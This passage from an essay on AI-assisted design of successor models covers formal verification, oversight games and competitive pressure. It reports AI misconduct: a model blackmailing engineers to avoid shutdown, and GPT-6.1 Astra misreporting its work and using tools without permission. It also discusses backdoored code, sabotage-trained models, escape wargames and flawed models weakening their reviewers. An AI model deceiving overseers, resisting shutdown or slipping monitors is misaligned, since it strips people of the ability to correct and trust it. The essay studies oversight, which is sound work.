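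Someone still has to decide what to prove. Anthropic's proofs apply to 239 particular entry points on a simplified model of one kind of computer, and the libraries may have other bugs. kirancodes.me describes another project, in which ten AI agents built a version of the compression program zlib and proved it correct. According to results quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), a test that ran the program 105 million times found no memory errors in the program's own code but found two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered.

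A valid proof can also prove the wrong thing. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from arithmetic. If 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) is nine times as large, or 45. Researchers gave an AI system the false claim that 3^(x+2) is 51 and had the system translate the claim into Lean. The AI specified that x was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

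Mismatches between a formal statement and its intended meaning are common. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, Lean accepted 89.5 percent of the graduate-level mathematical statements an AI agent produced, but only 60.5 percent had the intended meaning. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI did not state the theorem the accompanying paper claimed. People therefore still have to read the statement the AI has proved, but it is usually far shorter than the proof.

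### Why a trained network is different

Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, as OpenNET reports. RFC 1950 is a published standard that describes the zlib format exactly, so programmers can define precisely what counts as correct code.

A trained network has no such document. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that the training process adjusts, and people train networks largely because they cannot write out rules for the task. To prove that a successor never deceives its users, someone would first have to define deception mathematically for every possible conversation. Researchers can prove narrower claims, such as that slightly changing the pixels of a certain picture will not change how a small network classifies it, but these are far from what the engineer wants to know.

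Proving that the training code never crashes and carries out exactly the intended calculation would not help much, because the same code can produce a helpful system from one set of data and a harmful one from another. Screening the data would not fully solve the problem either, because Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

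Proofs could be more useful for the software around the network, which might be simple enough for the company to prove that it only displays text and never sends anything elsewhere. This would guarantee the last step of Karnofsky's program, in which the system reports its answer and stops, but not that the answer was honest or that a system built from it would be safe.

### When the reviewer is weaker than the designer

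Without a proof, people have to judge a successor by its behaviour, and they may have to rely on AI reviewers that are weaker than the system under review. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how much this weakness matters. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to oversee a "Houdini", whose aim is to defeat the oversight. There were four games:

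- In Mafia, a group tries to identify a secret opponent among its members.
- In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right.
- In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for a hidden fault in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to keep a fictional company's AI from escaping.

Engels and colleagues matched stronger and weaker models against each other and rated them with the Elo system, which chess players use. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

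p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

The Guard has a 50 percent chance of winning when the ratings are equal, 24 percent when it is 200 points behind, and 9 percent when it is 400 points behind.

Engels and colleagues rated each model separately as a Guard and as a Houdini. They then compared these ratings with the model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard because stronger models were more likely to produce a hidden fault that worked. Their working faults were no harder to spot.

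When the AI being overseen was 400 points ahead of its overseer in general ability, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10.0 percent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent in Wargames. It was 51.7 percent in Debate, but a judge who guesses is right half the time. The rates fell further when the AI being overseen was stronger.

These estimates already allow for dividing the work into steps. A trusted system can check one that is slightly stronger, which is then trusted to check an even stronger one. Smaller gaps in strength make each check easier, but every check has to succeed, so their probabilities of success multiply. In some of Engels and colleagues' calculations, several steps raised the chance of success from about 5 percent to about 95 percent. A single check worked best where the Houdini had the advantage even over an equally capable Guard.

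The human-mediated loop resembles this series of checks if each oracle helps the staff examine its successor. If the staff work unaided, the gap between their abilities and the oracles' grows with every generation, because the oracles improve much faster than people do.

The percentages are not forecasts for a real company. The games are simple, the models are far weaker than today's, the Houdinis were instructed to act as adversaries, and people could often have spotted the faults in Backdoor Code easily. The finding that the result depends heavily on the kind of check is more useful. Engels and colleagues recommend choosing forms of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from extra ability than its opponent does. Machine-checked proof is an extreme case, because a small program can reject an invalid proof however clever its author is.

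### How small failures add up

A review process that catches nearly every flaw can still miss one over many generations. Suppose every generation contains one serious flaw and each review has a 95 percent chance of catching it. If only human judgement takes time, 18 generations fit in a year, and the chance of catching every flaw is 0.95^18, or about 40 percent. With reviews that are 99 percent reliable, the chance is about 83 percent. For a 95 percent chance of catching them all, the company's reviews could miss only about one flaw in 350.

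It would be hard to show that a review was that good. One way is to plant flaws and see how many the reviewers find, as Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) did at Anthropic. They trained three models to sabotage the company and included two harmless ones. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and cleared both harmless models. This is encouraging, but the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing, and the sample was very small. A review that catches only 37 percent of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about one time in twenty. To be 95 percent confident that a review catches at least 95 percent of flaws, testers would need to see it catch 59 in a row. For at least 99 percent of flaws, they would need to see 299.

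The 40 percent figure is too pessimistic if serious flaws are rare. If only one generation in five has a serious flaw, reviews that catch 95 percent of such flaws have an 83 percent chance of missing none in 18 generations.

The calculation also assumes that the reviews are independent, meaning that reviewers who miss one flaw are no more likely to miss the next. Inherited flaws break this assumption. If one flaw passes from each system to its successor, the staff have 18 chances to find it. They would almost certainly find it within two or three generations if those chances were independent. But if they missed it because none of their tests looks for it, they will keep missing it, and 18 reviews will be no better than one. The company then has a 95 percent chance of catching the flaw at the start and a 5 percent chance of ending up with 18 systems that all have it.

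A missed flaw can also make later reviews worse. Treutlein and colleagues note that Anthropic already uses existing Claude models to help assess whether new ones are aligned. Suppose the reviewers' reliability drops from 95 percent to 50 percent after their first miss, because the flawed system is helping them. The chance of catching every flaw over 18 generations is still 40 percent, since the drop happens only after a miss, but the average number of missed flaws rises from 0.9 to about 3.6.

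Another reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two independent reviewers, each 95 percent reliable, would have about a 96 percent chance of catching all 18 flaws between them. If the new reviewer is a copy of the old one with the same blind spots, the chance stays at 40 percent. A model from another company may not be fully independent either. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in the same kind of fictional dilemma, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down.

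Reviews may also become less reliable as the designs get harder to understand. If the chance of missing a flaw starts at 1 percent and rises by one percentage point with each generation, the chance of catching all 18 flaws is 16 percent, compared with 83 percent if the chance of a miss stays at 1 percent.

Engels and colleagues suggest measuring this kind of risk by its half-life, the time until the chance of still being in control falls to one half. If each generation has a 5 percent chance of a miss, and any miss is enough to lose control, the half-life is 13.5 generations. This is about nine months if a generation takes 20 days, and 3.7 years if it takes 100. A slower loop therefore postpones the likely failure even if the reviews get no better, and gives people more time to improve them.

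### A model that failed its tests

In September 2026, OpenAI reviewers caught serious flaws in GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company cancelled the model's planned October release. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, describes the model as better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but less honest about what it had and had not done. The model also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

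A test of whether the model worked would have favoured releasing it. The reviewers found its faults without a mathematical definition of good behaviour, partly by noticing that it did worse than the previous model. Someone with an oracle can also compare each successor with the one before, but would need a fixed standard as well, because small increases in misbehaviour compound. If each successor misbehaves 2 percent more often than the last, the rate will be 43 percent higher after 18 generations.

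OpenAI's decision shows that a company will sometimes reject a more capable model because of what its testers find. But nobody knows how many flaws the tests missed, so their reliability is unknown. GPT-6.1 Astra was also an agent, so testers could compare its actions with its reports. An oracle takes no actions, so testers can't make that comparison. If it misdescribed a weakness in its own design, the staff would have to find that weakness themselves.

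### Withholding a release and stopping the loop

The loop can continue without a release to customers, as long as the company's own researchers can use the successor. Cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra did not in itself prevent OpenAI's staff from using it to develop the next model. Zeff reports that, instead of releasing Astra, the company would work on making future models safer, and that it expected them to be even more capable.

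Mills's sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. People at the companies were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, or whether to train new ones at all. Of these options, only a decision not to train would stop the loop in which models design their successors. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work. Such a delay lengthens the time between generations of models, which cancelling a release may not do.

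Unreleased models can be very useful and also dangerous. Mills notes that one produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and that others were responsible for a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Keeping a model internal may mean that fewer people check it, because customers and outside researchers cannot report faults in a system they never use. But the company earns no sales revenue from an internal model, so it may have less money for the next training run.

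For a failed test to interrupt the loop, the company has to stop its researchers from using the failed successor's designs, code and training data. It can then return to the last oracle that passed and ask for a different design. This sets the company back about a generation, unless it also decides not to build anything more capable.

Testers have to run a successor before they can reject it, however strict the rules are. An oracle is safer to test than an agent. If nobody may build anything from its answers until testing ends, the main remaining danger is that it persuades a tester to break that ban.

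## Whether competition removes people from the loop

Competition can lead a company to stop using its human reviewers, even if they are excellent. If the company spends 20 days judging each design and a rival skips that step, the rival completes more design rounds in a year. The company then has to decide whether the review is worth falling behind for.

In an email to Karnofsky on 25 May 2011, Tallinn described a world in which several groups each had a powerful oracle. He saw "enormous strategic pressure" on every group to improve its oracle's predictions, to sabotage the others, and to minimize the time its oracle sat idle, for example while it waited for a person's next instruction.

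Karnofsky agreed that the pressure would exist, especially towards sabotage, but thought it hardly mattered. He expected even a one-day lead in switching on such a system to be decisive, because its owner could quickly develop superweapons and stop the other projects. He therefore expected no long race in which idle hours could add up. Events have been closer to what Tallinn described. Several companies have had systems of comparable strength for years, and none has used one to shut down the rest.

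### Gwern's case for agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued more generally that this pressure would lead the owners of AI to turn tools into agents, because agents are worth more money and are also more intelligent.

The economic argument starts from the fact that people usually want results rather than advice. Someone who asks for a route, for example, wants to reach the destination. A person who approves every decision a trading program makes slows it down, and by Amdahl's law the benefit of removing her grows as the software improves. Gwern thought an owner might even replace her with an AI that was worse in many respects, if it was much faster or cheaper.

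The person in the loop may also stop contributing anything. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, weaker players did well by choosing among moves the program suggested. Gwern writes that from about 2007, roughly a decade after advanced chess began, teams increasingly lost because the human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

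Chess players can quickly find out whether a human improves a computer's play, because they can play hundreds of games and count the wins. A company whose reviewers are looking for a rare, dangerous successor gets no such feedback. If the reviewers find nothing in ten generations, their work looks like wasted time, even if they would have caught a dangerous successor in the eleventh. Competition could therefore push the company to remove reviewers who are still useful.

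Gwern's argument about intelligence is that an agent can do anything an oracle can, since it can choose to only answer questions. The best agent should therefore be at least as good as the best oracle, and better wherever actions help. Gwern calls this a trivial proof, and notes that it assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is pointless. The proof doesn't show how large the agent's advantage is.

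### Which advantages help to build better AI

Gwern lists many kinds of action that can make an AI system more capable. Some happen within a single calculation, such as focusing on the most relevant part of a question. Others are choices about which examples to train on, what architecture to use, and how to set hyperparameters such as the learning rate. An AI can also run experiments and use the results of each to choose the next.

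Only some of these require an agent, meaning a system that acts in the world. An oracle can choose what to focus on while it works out an answer. It can also choose the data, architecture and hyperparameters for its successor and list them in its design. But it can't try them, see the results and choose again. So the part of Gwern's argument about experiments matters most for the loop.

Suppose a setting has 1,024 possible values, arranged in order, and each test shows whether the best value lies above or below a chosen point. An agent can halve the range with each test and find the best value in 10 tests. If each test takes an hour, the agent finishes in 10 hours. If engineers bring results to an oracle once a day, the same 10 tests take ten days. The engineers could finish in one day by running 1,023 tests at once, or in two days by running 31 at once each day. Using the oracle this way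 therefore takes more time or more compute than using the agent.

An oracle could avoid the drawback in this example by writing a short script that halves the range automatically. That works when the oracle can foresee every result, but research often produces results that nobody foresaw, and then the script has to stop and wait for new instructions. A holder who keeps asking for scripts that can handle more unexpected results will eventually be running an agent.

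Developers have chosen agents over oracles, as Gwern predicted, but it is less clear whether they will also remove people from the loop. In September 2026, Claude was leading 26 percent of Anthropic's model research and development, still under human supervision, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026).

### Byrnes's defence of oracles

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thought that competition was a reason to favour oracles in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*. He assumed that researchers could build a powerful oracle that always gave honest answers, and asked whether it would be too uncompetitive to be worth building. Byrnes marked the post as low-confidence, and in 2022 he added that it contained some errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

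One of his replies is that the human-mediated loop can turn a weak oracle into a stronger one. This is a good answer to the objection that oracles will never be powerful enough. But if the objection is that a rival's agents will get there sooner, the reply works only when the rival's extra speed makes little difference, perhaps because both companies spend most of each round waiting for training runs of the same length.

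Byrnes's main reply was that people will have to agree to stop at some point, because however capable a safe system is, somebody will be able to build a more powerful and less safe one. He proposed stopping at oracles, with the rule that advanced AI may do nothing "except output pixels onto a screen". He thought outside auditors might be able to check this, whereas any line between acceptable and unacceptable agents would be blurry and unenforceable. He also thought a rogue employee could easily remove an agent's instruction to ask permission, but would find it harder to turn an oracle into an agent.

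That last claim is less plausible now that developers turn language models into agents by adding a fairly simple harness. Byrnes had suspected that the barrier was not very high. His rule about pixels has held up better, but it permits most of the loop, because a design for an agent is also pixels on a screen. The holder breaks the rule only by running the finished agent, so auditors would have to inspect what the company builds as well as what its oracle displays.

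A commenter on the post doubted that a company would respect such a line. If every upgrade so far had paid off, the company would insist that the next one was still permitted, particularly if a competitor was about to gain an advantage. Byrnes conceded that his argument is moot if no such agreement is possible. He had argued only that an agreement to stop at oracles would be easier to reach and enforce than one that allowed some agents.

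### Fear of losing control

An owner might also keep people in the loop to protect itself. Karnofsky expected even a greedy owner to be afraid of an AI that had changed beyond recognition. Ord adds a danger specific to repeated self-improvement: a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every system that comes after it.

Whether fear is enough depends on how a company weighs the danger against losing the race. Suppose two companies each have a 50 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100. If only one of them drops its reviewers, its chance rises to 80 percent. But each company that drops them adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost both companies 500.

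A company that drops its reviewers gains 30 in expected winnings and loses 25 in added risk, whatever its rival does, so both drop them. Their chances of winning are then even again, but they face a 10 percent chance of disaster, which leaves each 50 worse off than if both had kept their reviewers. If the disaster would cost each company more than 600, each would keep its reviewers even if the other dropped them.

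Self-interest alone leads a company to keep people in the loop only if it believes that the danger is large, that it would suffer the harm itself, and that its reviewers make a real difference. A less worried company may still want a limit if the limit also binds its rivals.

Many of the public statements by AI company leaders in 2026 fit this pattern. Fortune reported that several leaders joined a call in September to slow AI development. In *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Kanchwala reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to calls for pacing by supporting independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation. That month OpenAI also announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined research tasks. In June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had set out the company's goals in a note covered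 by TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'*, whose title quotes Altman.

OpenAI went further on 30 November, when Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, called in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want AI companies to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people become more capable. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future.

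In his commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is about right if the companies decide when the safeguards are good enough, but too harsh if someone else does. The proposal also limits what the loop may produce without requiring people to stay in it, so a company could automate its research completely and still stop at the agreed level.

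These statements are better evidence of what the leaders want from each other than of what they would do alone. The real test would be whether a company gave its reviewers another month when they wanted it and a rival was about to overtake the company.

### How much delay a lead can buy

A company that is far enough ahead can move slowly for a while and still keep its lead. Suppose its rival will reach the company's current level in 180 days and will then improve by the same amount per round, but without the 20 days the company spends on human judgement. The lead shrinks by 20 days each round, so the rival catches up after nine rounds.

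How long that takes depends on the rest of the cycle. If the leader needs 100 days per round and its rival needs 80, nine rounds take the leader 900 days, or about two and a half years. If faster research and training have cut the leader's round to 23 days and the rival's to 3, nine rounds take only 207 days, though the lead still allows the same number of reviews. The week's lead that Karnofsky imagined would be too short for even one review.

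The leader also has to know roughly how far ahead it is, and to keep its designs from being stolen. If it overestimates its rivals, it may drop a review it had time for. If a rival steals the latest design, the lead disappears, however carefully the company has used it.

Ord notes that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap in capability between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. A wider gap makes a lead more valuable and may give the leader more room to be careful. But it also gives the company in second place a stronger reason to drop its reviewers, because keeping them would put it further behind.

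### Rules that require human approval

Governments or companies could make human approval compulsory, so that nobody would gain an advantage by removing it. The best-known proposal of this kind came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading scientists and policy experts. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 experts signed a statement with five red lines for AI development at the second meeting, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The signatories included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao.

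IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* forbids any AI that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The ban also covers "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", so a developer could not avoid it by having the AI design a successor instead of changing itself.

The human-mediated loop nevertheless satisfies this rule, because the company's managers explicitly approve every successor and its engineers assist by building it. The red line does not require any of them to read or understand the designs. It also does not limit how many successors they build, how quickly they build them, or how powerful the last one is.

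The word "assistance" makes the rule stricter than one that required only approval. If an agent carried out the whole project and a manager just signed a form, the manager would have approved the project but arguably not assisted with it. However, it is unclear how much help would count, since an engineer who presses a button to start the training run has assisted in some sense.

The statement also requires that no system "be able to" do these things, so it covers capabilities as well as actions. An oracle complies because it cannot build anything. But if the loop produces an agent that could build its own successor without help, the company may cross the red line as soon as the agent exists, even if every step towards it was permitted. The company would need to test for that ability before giving the agent access to enough compute to use it.

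A later statement from the same series, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, would require developers to demonstrate to their national authorities that the systems they develop or deploy will not cross red lines like those from Beijing. An authority could then ask what a company's reviewers actually do. But if the authority used the Beijing wording as its standard, a company could pass by showing that a person had approved and helped to build each system.

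### Limits on the pace of improvement

A rule can also limit how fast the loop runs, whether people or AI systems run it. Ord has suggested several such rules. The mildest would require companies to report their generation times. Reporting would not slow the loop directly, but it could expose a company that had stopped reviewing its designs. If each generation takes ten days from start to finish, reviewers cannot be spending 20 days judging each design before the next generation begins. Reports that rivals could trust would also help a company that wants to keep its reviewers but fears that others have dropped theirs.

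Monthly limits on capability are harder to write because they need a measure of capability, and Ord shows how much can depend on which measure is chosen. Chess players' strength, for example, can be measured by Elo rating or by the odds of beating a given opponent. If a program rated 2,000 gains 40 points in a month, its rating rises by 2 percent, but its odds of beating that opponent rise by 26 percent. A limit of 10 percent a month would allow this improvement if it applied to the rating, but forbid it if it applied to the odds.

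Ord also warns that measurements of AI capability are rough and noisy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly notes that the most important requirements of a proposed federal AI framework, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist.

The draft SAFE AI Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation regulate both the pace of AI development and human involvement in it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the center could make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing their models. It could also require them to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim concludes that this would in effect let the center ban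 fully automated AI research.

The regulator could avoid having to measure capability by limiting inputs such as compute, which is easier to count. The word "meaningful" would let it demand more than the Beijing statement does, for example by requiring reviewers to show that they can find flaws planted in a design. Government evaluators would also test models before a company used them internally, which matters because the loop can run without a public release. A competing bill, the MONITOR Act, requires approval before release.

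Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the power to issue emergency orders would take effect almost immediately. A company could complete five rounds of a 100-day cycle in that time, or 23 rounds of a 23-day cycle. Two Democrats and a Republican are sponsoring the bill, which is still a draft. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes it as a floor that states could exceed in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

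On 7 December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would apply to the five companies moving fastest. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), it would cap the share of compute they could devote to recursive self-improvement and make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. A state agency would review both limits every quarter. These limits would slow the work without stopping it, though one aim of the wider legislative package is a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

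The waiting period is the simplest of these limits to check, because an inspector needs to know only when the company finished one model and when it began using it to train the next. It would set a minimum generation time, which in Ord's model is enough to rule out growth to infinity by a fixed date. But it would not limit the gain per generation, and a company that had to wait three months between models would have good reason to make each one a bigger improvement. Because the cap on compute is a fixed share of the company's total, it would triple in any year that the total tripled.

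Neither limit is certain to cover a loop that uses an oracle. Focal News describes the bill's target as AI systems that build more capable successors, and a company could argue that its engineers, not its oracle, built the new system. Lawmakers could close this gap by covering every project that uses an AI's designs or code. That would include nearly every project at Anthropic, where Claude already writes most of the code.
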